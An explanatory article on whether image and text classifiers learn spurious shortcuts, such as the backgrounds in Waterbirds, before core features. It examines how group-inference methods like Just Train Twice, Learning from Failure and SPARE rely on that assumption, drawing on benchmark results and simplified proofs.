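# The assumption that shortcuts are learned before core features when groups are inferred without annotations

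## What group inference without annotations assumes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into species, after training on examples that people have labelled. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers to lower its loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. The program can therefore learn any pattern that lowers the loss, including patterns that have nothing to do with the task. In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) mention neural networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. Such a network can be very accurate on average and still misclassify patients for whom the usual link between token and disease does not hold.

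Group inference is one way of repairing such a classifier when nobody has recorded which examples carry the misleading pattern. A practitioner trains a first model, guesses from its behaviour which examples go against the pattern, and trains again with more weight on those. The guess usually relies on the premise that the misleading pattern is easier than the intended one, so the model learns it first and its early mistakes mark the examples where the pattern breaks. Although these methods are popular, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, list this premise among the field's "tenuous assumptions" before proving a version of it.

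### The Waterbirds example

Much of the argument takes place on a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, either open water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, puffins, mallards and so on) from landbirds, meaning everything else. In the training set they put 95 per cent of each class on its matching background. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, give the resulting counts:

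| Group | Training examples | Share | Classifier that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | right |

In this example, the bird is the core feature, the property that should determine the label. The background is the shortcut, or spurious feature, which is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere. A group is all examples with the same label and the same shortcut value. The shortcut and label agree in the majority groups and disagree in the minority groups. The correlation strength is the share of training examples in which they agree.

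The two minority groups hold 184 + 56 = 240 of the 4,795 training examples, or 5 per cent. A classifier that used only the background would get all 240 wrong and the other 4,555 right, for a training accuracy of 95 per cent. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) reports the same figure.

Average accuracy on the test set would not reveal the problem either. The test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, but Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their training shares when they report an average, so the background classifier would score 95 per cent there too. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately, which is zero for the background classifier.

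Standard training minimises the average loss over all training examples, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM). For $n$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, model parameters $\theta$ and loss $\ell$, it looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta).$$

The 56 waterbirds on land supply 1.2 per cent of the terms in that sum, so getting them wrong adds little to the total. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in this way until it classified every training example correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3 per cent on average and 60.0 per cent on the worst group. So a real network does not end up relying on the background alone, but it still misclassifies two in five test images from its worst group, despite getting every training example from that group right.

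That 60 per cent figure for standard training varies between studies of the same dataset. Liu and colleagues got 72.6 per cent. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, got 85.5 after choosing settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set (examples held back for tuning). Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, got 57.3. A method's improvement over standard training therefore depends considerably on which study's standard training result is used for comparison.

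### Other datasets, and what annotations buy

Three more datasets recur, and the counts below come from Idrissi and colleagues. CelebA has 162,770 training images of celebrity faces, labelled blond or not blond. The shortcut is gender, since 94 per cent of the blond faces belong to women and only 1,387 belong to men. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, since 76 per cent of the pairs with such a word are contradictions. CivilComments consists of online comments, labelled toxic or not toxic. The shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity, since 16 per cent of comments with such a mention are toxic, compared with 8 per cent of the others.

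These datasets fit the vocabulary less well than Waterbirds does. CelebA has more non-blond women (71,629) than non-blond men (66,874), so one of its "minority" groups is the largest group in the data, and gender and hair colour match in the expected way in only 55 per cent of the images. The shortcut mainly harms performance on blond men. In MultiNLI, only about 7 per cent of the pairs contain one of the listed negation words. A claim about "the shortcut" that is clearly true of Waterbirds may need restating before it makes sense for the other three.

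When somebody has annotated every training example with its group, a direct remedy exists. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average over examples with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The 56 waterbirds on land now count for as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land, and whenever they have the highest average loss they are the whole objective.

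Group DRO alone helps less than one would hope, because a large network can drive its loss to nearly zero in every group. The average and maximum group losses are then both nearly zero, so minimising one gives nearly the same result as minimising the other. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, where standard training and Group DRO both reached 41.1 per cent accuracy on the worst group. They had to keep the network from fitting the training data completely, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. With the penalty, Group DRO reached 84.6 per cent on the worst group of Waterbirds and 86.7 per cent on that of CelebA.

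The same penalty made standard training worse. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent. Even on the training examples, accuracy was only 35.7 per cent for the worst group, against 97.6 per cent overall. When a network cannot fit every training example, the ones it fails to fit come disproportionately from the minority, so its errors are a clue to which examples belong to the minority.

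### The two-stage recipe

The laborious part of Group DRO is annotation, because someone must identify the shortcut and label it on every training example. Group inference is meant to derive these labels from a model's behaviour instead.

A network's training errors are the clearest clue to group membership very early in training. Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training on Waterbirds after one epoch, a single pass through the data, and found an average test accuracy of 93.8 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7 per cent. These are close to the 95 and 0 per cent that a classifier using only the background would score. The network correctly classified 7.1 per cent of the worst group's training examples, so a list of its training errors at that point would contain almost the whole group, but by the end of training the list would be empty.

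The general procedure has three steps spread over two rounds of training:

1. Train an identification model, whose only job is to reveal which examples are likely to be in minority groups.
2. Infer the groups from that model's errors, outputs or internal features.
3. Give the inferred minority more weight, and train the final model on the reweighted data.

Suppose the middle step inferred the groups in Waterbirds perfectly. The majority outnumbers the minority by 4,555 to 240, or about 19 to 1, so the practitioner would count each minority example 19 times. Landbirds would then make up 77 per cent of the pictures on land and the same share of those on water, so the background would no longer help a model predict the type of bird.

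Methods differ mostly in how they infer the groups. Just Train Twice uses the misclassified training examples, known as the error set. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) describes two other approaches. GEORGE clusters the network's internal representations at the end of training, and EIIL searches for the split of the data whose two parts the first model suits most unequally. The paper's own method, SPARE, clusters the network's outputs in the first epochs and samples from each cluster in inverse proportion to its size.

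The first model does not have to be stopped early. In Automatic Feature Reweighting, Qiu and colleagues train it to convergence, the point where further training changes little, on 80 per cent of the training data. The model has never seen the remaining 20 per cent, so it still does badly on the minority examples there. Qiu and colleagues then retrain only its last layer, giving the most weight to the held-out examples it predicted worst.

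*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) found that several methods that infer the shortcut from training dynamics improved modestly on standard training, but less than methods that had group annotations.

### Four claims inside one assumption

Call the premise behind early errors the learned-first assumption. It bundles together four claims, and a dataset can satisfy some of them without the others:

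1. The shortcut is easier than the core feature.
2. The model learns the shortcut in an earlier phase of training.
3. During that phase, minority examples stand out in some measurable way.
4. A practitioner can find the phase without group labels.

Researchers have not agreed on what "easier" means. Yang and colleagues use a noise-to-signal ratio, roughly how much a feature varies from example to example divided by how strong it is. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, build their features from Boolean functions (rules over strings of plus and minus ones) and measure a feature's complexity by how long it takes to learn in training. That comes close to defining "easier" as "learned sooner", but it doesn't settle what happens when both features are present and compete. No definition guarantees that the shortcut is easier. If a model is trained on the Waterbirds pictures to predict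 the background instead of the bird, the bird becomes the shortcut, and it is presumably the harder of the two to learn.

A shortcut can also be easier to learn than the core feature without there being a period when the model learns only the shortcut. If the shortcut is only slightly easier, the model may learn both features at once, and stopping training at any epoch leaves it with each partly learned. Its errors would then include both minority examples and examples that are hard for some other reason.

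A model that has not yet learned the core feature may still make errors that don't help identify minority examples. Early in training, for example, a network might have learned only that most birds are landbirds and answer "landbird" every time. Its error set would then be all 1,113 waterbirds. Only 5 per cent of these (56) are minority examples, the same share as in the full dataset, and the set includes none of the 184 landbirds on water. Upweighting the error set would balance the two classes but leave the background as predictive within each class as before. If the shortcut and label agree in every training example (complete correlation), there are no minority examples to find, even if the model learns the shortcut cleanly before the core feature.

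Group inference also depends on how long the first model trains. Qiu and colleagues, in their paper on Automatic Feature Reweighting, point out that the error set approaches the whole training set if training is too short and becomes nearly empty if it is too long. In practice, people choose the epoch by checking worst-group accuracy on validation examples with group labels. Kumar objects that this brings back the supervision the methods were meant to avoid. The objection seems fair, although labelling a small validation set is much cheaper than labelling the training data. Labelling also requires somebody to know what the shortcut is. Yang and colleagues think theory can help by narrowing the search to the first few epochs.

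A method that inspects a finished model, as Kumar's does, does not require an early phase in which shortcuts are learned first, or a way to find that phase. It still requires minority examples to differ measurably from the rest.

Researchers have taken four broad positions on the assumption that shortcuts are learned before core features. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, hold that a shortcut harms a classifier only when it is easier to learn than the core feature, so the network learns every harmful shortcut first. Qiu, Kuang and Goel reply that separate learning phases are a property of the benchmarks, whose shortcuts are far simpler than their core features. Kumar, along with Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, focuses on memorization instead of timing. On this view, networks fit minority examples one by one from their individual details, which leaves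 traces that last beyond the early epochs. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that inputs and labels alone cannot identify which feature is the shortcut, so any method that succeeds without further information relies on an assumption that cannot be tested with those data.

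## The case that harmful shortcuts are learned first

Group inference from early errors may find only shortcuts that are easier to learn than the core feature, but its defenders argue that no others need finding. On their account, a network with two usable features relies on whichever is easier, so a harder shortcut does no harm, however closely it tracks the label.

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) explicitly assume that harmful shortcuts are learned first. They illustrate this with a network that sorts pictures of numbers into even and odd. If every even number in the training set has a composite number printed in the corner, and every odd number has a prime, the corner number predicts the label perfectly. But telling primes from composites is harder than telling even from odd, so the network should ignore the corner. A white patch on every odd number would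 be just as predictive but very easy to learn, and it would ruin the classifier.

### Swapping the target and the shortcut

The main experiment behind this position comes from Nam and colleagues, who used datasets in which either of two attributes can serve as the label. In Colored MNIST, 99 per cent of the training images show a handwritten digit in the colour assigned to that digit, and the rest show it in one of the other nine colours. They trained one network to predict the digit, with colour as the shortcut, and another to predict the colour, with the digit as the shortcut. Corrupted CIFAR-10 allows the same swap between ten kinds of object and ten kinds of image damage, such as snow, fog and pixelation. The test sets contain every combination equally often, so a classifier that used only the shortcut would score 10 per cent.

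| Dataset | Target | Shortcut | Accuracy after biased training | Accuracy after unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corruption | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

A second set of corruptions, mostly noise and blur, gave almost the same result, with 21.07 against 79.65 per cent for objects and 98.64 against 99.80 per cent for corruptions. The correlation is equally strong in both directions, so its strength can't explain why only one direction does serious damage.

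Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if a model trained on the biased data does worse on unbiased test data than a model trained on unbiased data, and benign otherwise. The definition has no threshold for how much worse. The "benign" bias in Corrupted CIFAR-10 does slight harm, raising the error rate from 0.38 to 1.66 per cent, though this is much smaller than the loss of 57 points in the other direction.

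The 50.34 per cent figure also suggests that a network can rely on both features at once. A tenth of the test images have the matching colour, and the network classifies practically all of those correctly. On the other nine tenths it scores 44.83 per cent, far above what colour alone would give. It has learned a good deal about digits, but it still classifies by colour instead about half the time when the two conflict.

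The evidence on timing comes from loss curves. When the bias is malignant, the loss on majority examples quickly falls to almost zero, while the loss on minority examples first rises and only starts to fall once the majority loss is near zero. The initial rise is expected, because a network that increasingly predicts 3 from the color red also assigns more probability to 3 when shown a red 7. When the bias is benign, the two curves are almost indistinguishable. Nam and colleagues liken the malignant case to training on partly wrong labels, where networks fit the common patterns before the random mistakes.

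### Measuring "easier" without looking at the harm

This argument risks being circular. Nam and colleagues observe that colour harms a digit classifier but digits don't harm a colour classifier, and they infer that colour is easier to learn. If harm is the only evidence of ease, the claim that only easier shortcuts do harm cannot be wrong. The formal definition from Murali and colleagues has a similar problem because it defines harm in terms of difficulty. It counts a shortcut as harmful if breaking its correlation with the label makes the label harder for the model to predict.

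Murali and colleagues' experiment is better than their definition because it measures difficulty separately. Prediction depth is the number of layers a network needs before the answer from a simple classifier applied to each layer's output stops changing. They measured the average depth for several small image datasets, then stacked pairs of images with the shortcut on top and the core feature below. The shortcut matched the label in every training image. They blanked out the top half at test time.

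| Core feature (depth) | Shortcut (depth) | Accuracy from the core feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Photographs (6.8) | 98.95% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.75% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Photographs (6.8) | 98.30% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50.48% |
| Digits (2.2) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | 68.78% |

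Each task has two classes, so chance accuracy is 50 per cent. Depth predicts the outcome in all six cases, although the last result is noisy, with accuracy varying by about 20 points between runs. That pair also has the smallest difference in depth. The other pairs differ widely in depth, so the experiment provides little evidence about shortcuts that are only slightly easier or harder than the core feature.

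Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a measure taken before any training on the task matched which attributes networks represented more strongly afterwards. They generated images that varied in colour, shape and texture, and tested how well a linear classifier could decode each attribute from an untrained network. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. When two of the attributes predicted the label equally well in the training data, the trained networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. The order was the same in two architectures. They measured how well a network represents an attribute, which is close to how much it uses that attribute but not identical.

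Researchers can also make a shortcut gradually easier to learn and see whether the harm grows. Nam and colleagues did this by increasing the severity of image damage over four levels, and a standard network's accuracy on objects fell from 35.37 to 29.30, 26.44 and 22.72 per cent. This only partly answers the charge of circularity, since heavier damage also makes the objects harder to recognise and would lower accuracy somewhat even without a shortcut. When they varied how consistent each colour was on Colored MNIST, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, perhaps because colour was already so easy to learn that making it more consistent made no difference.

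A cleaner case comes from *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), which compares two optimisers, the procedures that update a network's parameters during training. The task was digit recognition with an extra pixel that gave away the label in training. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did better than the newer optimiser Muon because SGD is biased towards the dominant feature, which was the digit. Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough to make the shortcut dominant. The paper's explanation is that Muon learns both features at the same time. If so, the order of learning depends partly on the optimiser, and an identification model trained with Muon might have no early phase of shortcut learning to exploit.

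How easily a network learns a shortcut also depends on its architecture. Murali and colleagues describe a white patch whose position, bottom left or bottom right, reveals the label. A network that processes patches of the image separately and ignores their order cannot use the position, so the shortcut is harmless to it, while a simple fully connected network learns it readily. The identification model should therefore be chosen so that the same features are easy to learn for it and for the final model.

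Correlation strength still matters. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) tested standard training on digits with coloured backgrounds, varying only the correlation between colour and digit. Accuracy on unbiased test images was 89.1 per cent at a correlation of 99.0 per cent, 72.1 at 99.5, 33.4 at 99.7 and 10.4 at 99.9. The paper concludes that colour had "become easier" to learn, but the colours themselves never changed, so it is inferring ease of learning from the model's reliance on colour, which is circular. It then gives two conditions for a malignant bias, an easier pattern and a strong enough correlation, which seems a better description. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) likewise separates the strength of a shortcut feature from the share of examples in which it agrees with the label in its theory.

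The defenders' argument still holds reasonably well with this amendment. It would fail if a strong enough correlation could make a harder shortcut harmful, but in the stacked images the harder shortcuts did almost no damage even though the correlation was complete.

There is also some evidence on timing from real data. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where the shortcut is a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The network separated sick from healthy patients well when the sick ones had drains (an AUC of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) and much less well when they didn't (0.74). After the first epoch, many images already had a suspiciously low prediction depth, and heat maps suggested that the early layers were responding to drains and other irrelevant marks. Interpreting heat maps takes judgement, but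 this shortcut occurred naturally in the data. There are also proofs for simple artificial problems, such as the one LaBonte and Muthukumar study.

### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues turned these observations into a method called Learning from Failure. It trains two networks side by side, a biased one, $f_B$, that is meant to learn the shortcut, and a debiased one, $f_D$, that is meant to learn what the first one misses. For each batch of training examples, the method does the following:

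1. It updates $f_B$ with a loss that favours examples the network already gets right.
2. It compares the two networks' losses on each example and computes a weight, which is high when $f_B$ does worse.
3. It updates $f_D$ with the ordinary loss multiplied by that weight.

The ordinary loss is cross-entropy, $\mathrm{CE}=-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The biased network uses generalised cross-entropy instead:

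$$\mathrm{GCE}=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches zero this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger $q$, the difference shows in the gradient, the quantity that determines how far each example moves the parameters:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=p_y^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}.$$

Nam and colleagues set $q=0.7$. An example whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9 then keeps 93 per cent of its ordinary gradient, one at 0.1 keeps 20 per cent, and one at 0.01 keeps 4 per cent. Once the network starts to favour the shortcut, minority examples lose most of their influence and can't correct the network.

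The loss and the value of $q$ come from *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018), which used them to reduce the influence of mislabelled examples. Learning from Failure uses the same property for the opposite purpose, because the examples with little influence on $f_B$ are the ones that should get more weight in training $f_D$. It probably emphasises mislabelled examples too, since these also go against the easy pattern.

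The weight for the debiased network is the relative difficulty of the example:

$$W(x)=\frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\mathrm{CE}(f_D(x),y)}.$$

In a dataset where most red digits are 3s, suppose $f_B$ gives the correct label of a red 7 a probability of 0.05 and $f_D$ gives it 0.5. The losses are then 3.00 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.81. For a red 3, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.8, the losses are 0.01 and 0.22 and the weight is 0.04. An example with the same loss under both networks gets a weight of 0.5, so a high loss alone isn't enough for a high weight. In practice, the method uses a running average of each loss to keep the weights stable.

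At a correlation of 99 per cent between shortcut and label, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on unbiased test data from 50.34 to 74.01 per cent on Colored MNIST and from 22.72 to 41.37 per cent on Corrupted CIFAR-10. On the hair-colour task in CelebA, it raised accuracy on the minority groups from 52.52 to 81.24 per cent, close to Group DRO's 83.40 per cent.

When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy, their method's gain disappeared, and it scored 49.90 per cent on Colored MNIST and 25.15 per cent on Corrupted CIFAR-10. An ordinary network scores 44.83 per cent on minority digits, which shows that it learns part of the core feature along with the shortcut. Its losses are therefore a poor guide to which examples are in the minority. With the generalised loss, the biased network was close to random guessing on those digits. So networks naturally began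 learning the shortcut earlier, but the method needed a special loss to separate the minority examples cleanly from the rest.

The method also needs the dataset to contain a shortcut. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner must know whether the dataset has a bias of the right kind, which they describe as yes-or-no knowledge that is much cheaper to obtain than annotations. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied Learning from Failure to training data without any shortcut. Accuracy fell from 94.1 per cent under standard training to 70.2 on Colored MNIST, and from 67.9 to 52.0 on Corrupted CIFAR-10. With no shortcut to learn, the biased network learns the core feature. The method then treats that feature as a shortcut, so the debiased network gives little weight to good examples. When Kuang and colleagues scrambled the images for the biased network, which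 destroys the shapes of the objects, accuracy rose to 93.2 per cent on Colored MNIST and 57.3 on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice, from Liu and colleagues, is simpler. It has no special loss and no second network running alongside the first. Its error set is whatever the identification model $\hat f_{\mathrm{id}}$ gets wrong after $T$ epochs of standard training:

$$E=\{(x_i,y_i):\hat f_{\mathrm{id}}(x_i)\neq y_i\}.$$

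It then trains a final model from the start, counting each example in this error set $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ times:

$$J(\theta,E)=\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(x,y;\theta)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(x,y;\theta).$$

The two models share an architecture. The results depend heavily on $T$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$, which Liu and colleagues tuned on annotated validation data. They chose one epoch and a weight of 50 for CelebA, and two epochs and a weight of 6 for the two text datasets.

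The Waterbirds experiment used 60 epochs and a weight of 100. Sixty epochs is hardly early in the ordinary sense, even on a small dataset. The identification model also had a very low learning rate and a strong penalty on large weights, which kept it from fitting every example. Its errors therefore come as much from these limits as from stopping training at the right moment.

The table below shows worst-group accuracy on the four standard datasets. The last column gives Just Train Twice's improvement over standard training as a share of Group DRO's.

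| Dataset | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

The shares average 75 per cent, the figure in the revised version of the paper. Liu and colleagues' abstract on the conference's proceedings page gives 85 per cent, which doesn't match these results. The gains came with a drop in average accuracy, which was a mean of 4.2 points below that of the best method on each of the four datasets.

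The error set comes from the first model and stays fixed, and this matters. When Liu and colleagues instead replaced it every 10 epochs with the final model's current errors, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent when they replaced it every 50 epochs. This fits the idea that a model's errors are informative only while it relies on the shortcut, although Liu and colleagues consider the reason for the difference an open question.

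### Who is in the error set

If the learned-first assumption were the whole explanation, the error set would consist mainly of minority examples. Liu and colleagues report each group's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. Landbirds on water, for example, are 3.8 per cent of the training data and have an enrichment of 6.97, so they make up about 27 per cent of the error set.

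Liu and colleagues also report that the error set contains 87.5 per cent of the waterbirds on land, which is 49 of the 56, and that these are 19.1 per cent of the set. It must therefore hold about 257 examples, and approximate counts follow for the other groups:

| Group | Training examples | Enrichment | Share of error set | Number in error set | Share of group misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
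| Waterbird on land | 56 | 15.92 | 19% | 49 | 88% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.97 | 27% | 69 | 37% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 53% | 136 | 13% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 1% | 4 | 0.1% |

More than half the error set belongs to a majority group, waterbirds on water. The background clearly matters, because the network misclassifies birds of either class far more often when they are on the wrong one. But the errors also track the rarity of the class. Waterbirds are 23 per cent of the training data and about 72 per cent of the errors, while the network correctly classifies most landbirds on water, even though they are a minority group.

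With each error counted 100 times, waterbirds make up roughly 56 per cent of the pictures on land and 67 per cent of those on water, compared with 2 and 85 per cent in the original data. The background therefore loses most of its value for predicting the type of bird, and waterbirds are no longer rare.

When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.7 per cent. The removal may have reversed the shortcut, so that water now predicted landbirds. By the same arithmetic, if the weight stays at 100, waterbirds make up only about 13 per cent of the pictures on water but still 56 per cent of those on land. Which individual birds are in the set hardly matters, since exchanging each one for a random example from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

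Liu and colleagues also used the true annotations to upweight exactly the minority examples, as a perfect detector would. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9 per cent on Waterbirds and 57.2 on CelebA, well below the 86.7 and 81.1 of Just Train Twice. Part of the reason is that a single weight for all minority examples leaves the classes unbalanced, and on CelebA it also upweights non-blond women, who are already the largest group. Still, Just Train Twice works better with its flawed list of examples than with the correct one, so the usual explanation, that it finds the minority, can't account for all of its success.

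On CelebA, blond people of either sex make up about 85 per cent of the error set but 15 per cent of the training data. The imbalance is more extreme on CivilComments, where every toxic group has an enrichment of about 8.5, whichever identity the comment mentions, and no non-toxic group exceeds 0.09. Toxic comments are 11 per cent of the data, so an error set of all the toxic comments and nothing else would give each toxic group an enrichment of 8.8. The identification model has apparently learned to predict "not toxic" for almost every comment, and the method's best result, closing 95 per cent of the gap, comes from something very close to balancing the classes. Liu and colleagues note that simple label balancing does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset.

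MultiNLI has three classes of equal size, so class imbalance can't produce the errors. The errors do reflect the shortcut. Contradictions with a negation word have an enrichment of only 0.19, while the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, has 2.2. But that group makes up only 2.2 per cent of the error set, and Just Train Twice closed a smaller share of the gap on MultiNLI than on the other datasets.

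Idrissi and colleagues later compared Just Train Twice with plain class reweighting, which samples the classes equally often without trying to find minority groups. Average worst-group accuracy over the four datasets was 73.5 per cent for standard training, 74.1 for Just Train Twice and 76.2 for class reweighting. Just Train Twice clearly beat standard training only on CivilComments, where class reweighting did equally well. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) explains that this baseline is so strong because groups are subdivisions of classes, so balancing the classes partly balances the groups too.

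Class imbalance cannot explain the results on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, because the ten classes in each dataset are about equally common. The gains of Learning from Failure there must come from separating majority from minority examples within each class. The best evidence that early learning reveals harmful shortcuts therefore comes from datasets to which researchers added a very easy shortcut that matches the label in at least 95 per cent of examples.

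## When gradient descent provably learns the shortcut first

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For simplified networks and data, researchers have proved that gradient descent learns a shortcut before the core feature under certain conditions. These conditions clarify in what sense the shortcut must be easier to learn than the core feature for early errors to reveal the minority.

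### The first training steps

Yang and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input is a sum of three vectors:

$$x_i = v_c + v_s + \xi_i.$$

Here $v_c$ is the core feature of the example's class, $v_s$ is its shortcut and $\xi_i$ is random noise. Every example in a class has the same core vector, as if all waterbirds looked alike apart from noise.

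The analysis builds on an earlier proof that a wide network with enough training data starts out behaving almost like a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. In the first steps, each training example pushes the weights towards its own label. All the examples in a class push its core feature in the same direction. A shortcut that occurs in both classes gets opposing pushes, which partly cancel. After $t$ steps, the two contributions to the output are therefore roughly proportional to

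$$\text{core: } t\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n},\qquad \text{shortcut: } t\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers with shortcut $s$ in that class and in the other one. Both contributions grow linearly with time, and the shortcut's grows faster the more unevenly the classes share it. In Waterbirds, 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds have a water background, a surplus of 873, while all 1,113 waterbirds push the waterbird feature. By this formula, the water background would dominate the early output if its squared length were more than about 1.27 times that of the bird.

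The core feature contributes equally to the output for every example in a class, so the shortcut separates majority examples from minority ones. Water pushes the output towards "waterbird" and land pushes it towards "landbird". Yang and colleagues prove that the outputs separate nearly all examples into majority and minority, provided the gap between the two groups' outputs is large compared with the noise.

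This requirement is weaker than the learned-first assumption because the shortcut doesn't have to be the stronger feature. The network could classify every waterbird on land correctly and still give those birds visibly lower scores than waterbirds on water. A method that relies on misclassified examples would miss them, but clustering the scores could find them.

The proof is less reassuring about tiny groups. It bounds the linear approximation's average error over the whole dataset, so the error could still be large on a small fraction of examples. That step doesn't seem to rule out a very small minority group consisting mostly of such examples.

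### When the shortcut crowds out the core feature

Somewhat later the approximate linear model converges, and the noise-to-signal ratio becomes important. For a feature with noise $\sigma$ it is $R=\sigma/\|v\|$. Suppose the classes are balanced and the minority groups are a vanishing share of the data. Yang and colleagues prove that the core feature's contribution to the output at this point is at most

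$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,R_s}{R_c}+\text{a small error},$$

where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the ratios for the shortcut and the core feature. In the majority groups both features indicate the label, and the best linear model relies mostly on the less noisy one, much as one would trust the steadier of two thermometers.

The labels are ±1, so a contribution of 1 would be enough to predict the label from the core feature alone. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the bound is 0.14. If it is half, the bound is 0.71, and if the two are equal, the bound is 1.41, which is too large to exclude a contribution of 1. The shortcut therefore has to be much less noisy than the core feature for the bound to be small.

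Yang and colleagues conclude that the network will not learn the core features of the majority groups, but their theorem covers only one moment in training, and their argument for the rest is informal. They argue that the shortcut already brings the majority's loss close to zero, so the network has little loss left to reduce by learning the core feature, and that it later overfits the few minority examples. The bound, unlike the separation result, also assumes that the linear approximation still holds when the network receives a single feature on its own. They checked this assumption on coloured digits.

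Even in this simple model, a shortcut can be learned first without doing lasting harm. Suppose the shortcut has length 2 and noise 1, the core feature has length 1 and noise 0.1, and the correlation strength is 95 per cent with balanced classes. The shortcut's contribution at first grows 3.6 times as fast as the core feature's, which is its squared length of 4 times the surplus of 0.95 − 0.05. But its noise-to-signal ratio is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the core feature, so the bound gives no reason to expect the network to keep relying on it.

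### Clustering the early outputs

SPARE, the method that Yang and colleagues base on this analysis, has three steps:

1. Train the network for an epoch or two.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's outputs. The number of clusters comes from the silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples are to their own cluster than to the next one.
3. Train with each example sampled in proportion to $1/|V|^{\lambda}$, where $|V|$ is the size of its cluster.

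With $\lambda=1$, all clusters in a class appear equally often. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 when the silhouette score is at least 0.9 and to 2 or 3 otherwise, and they used 3 on Waterbirds. If the clusters matched the true groups exactly, this setting would draw waterbirds on land about 356 times as often as waterbirds on water, which would more than reverse the shortcut. The clusters are presumably closer in size than the groups are.

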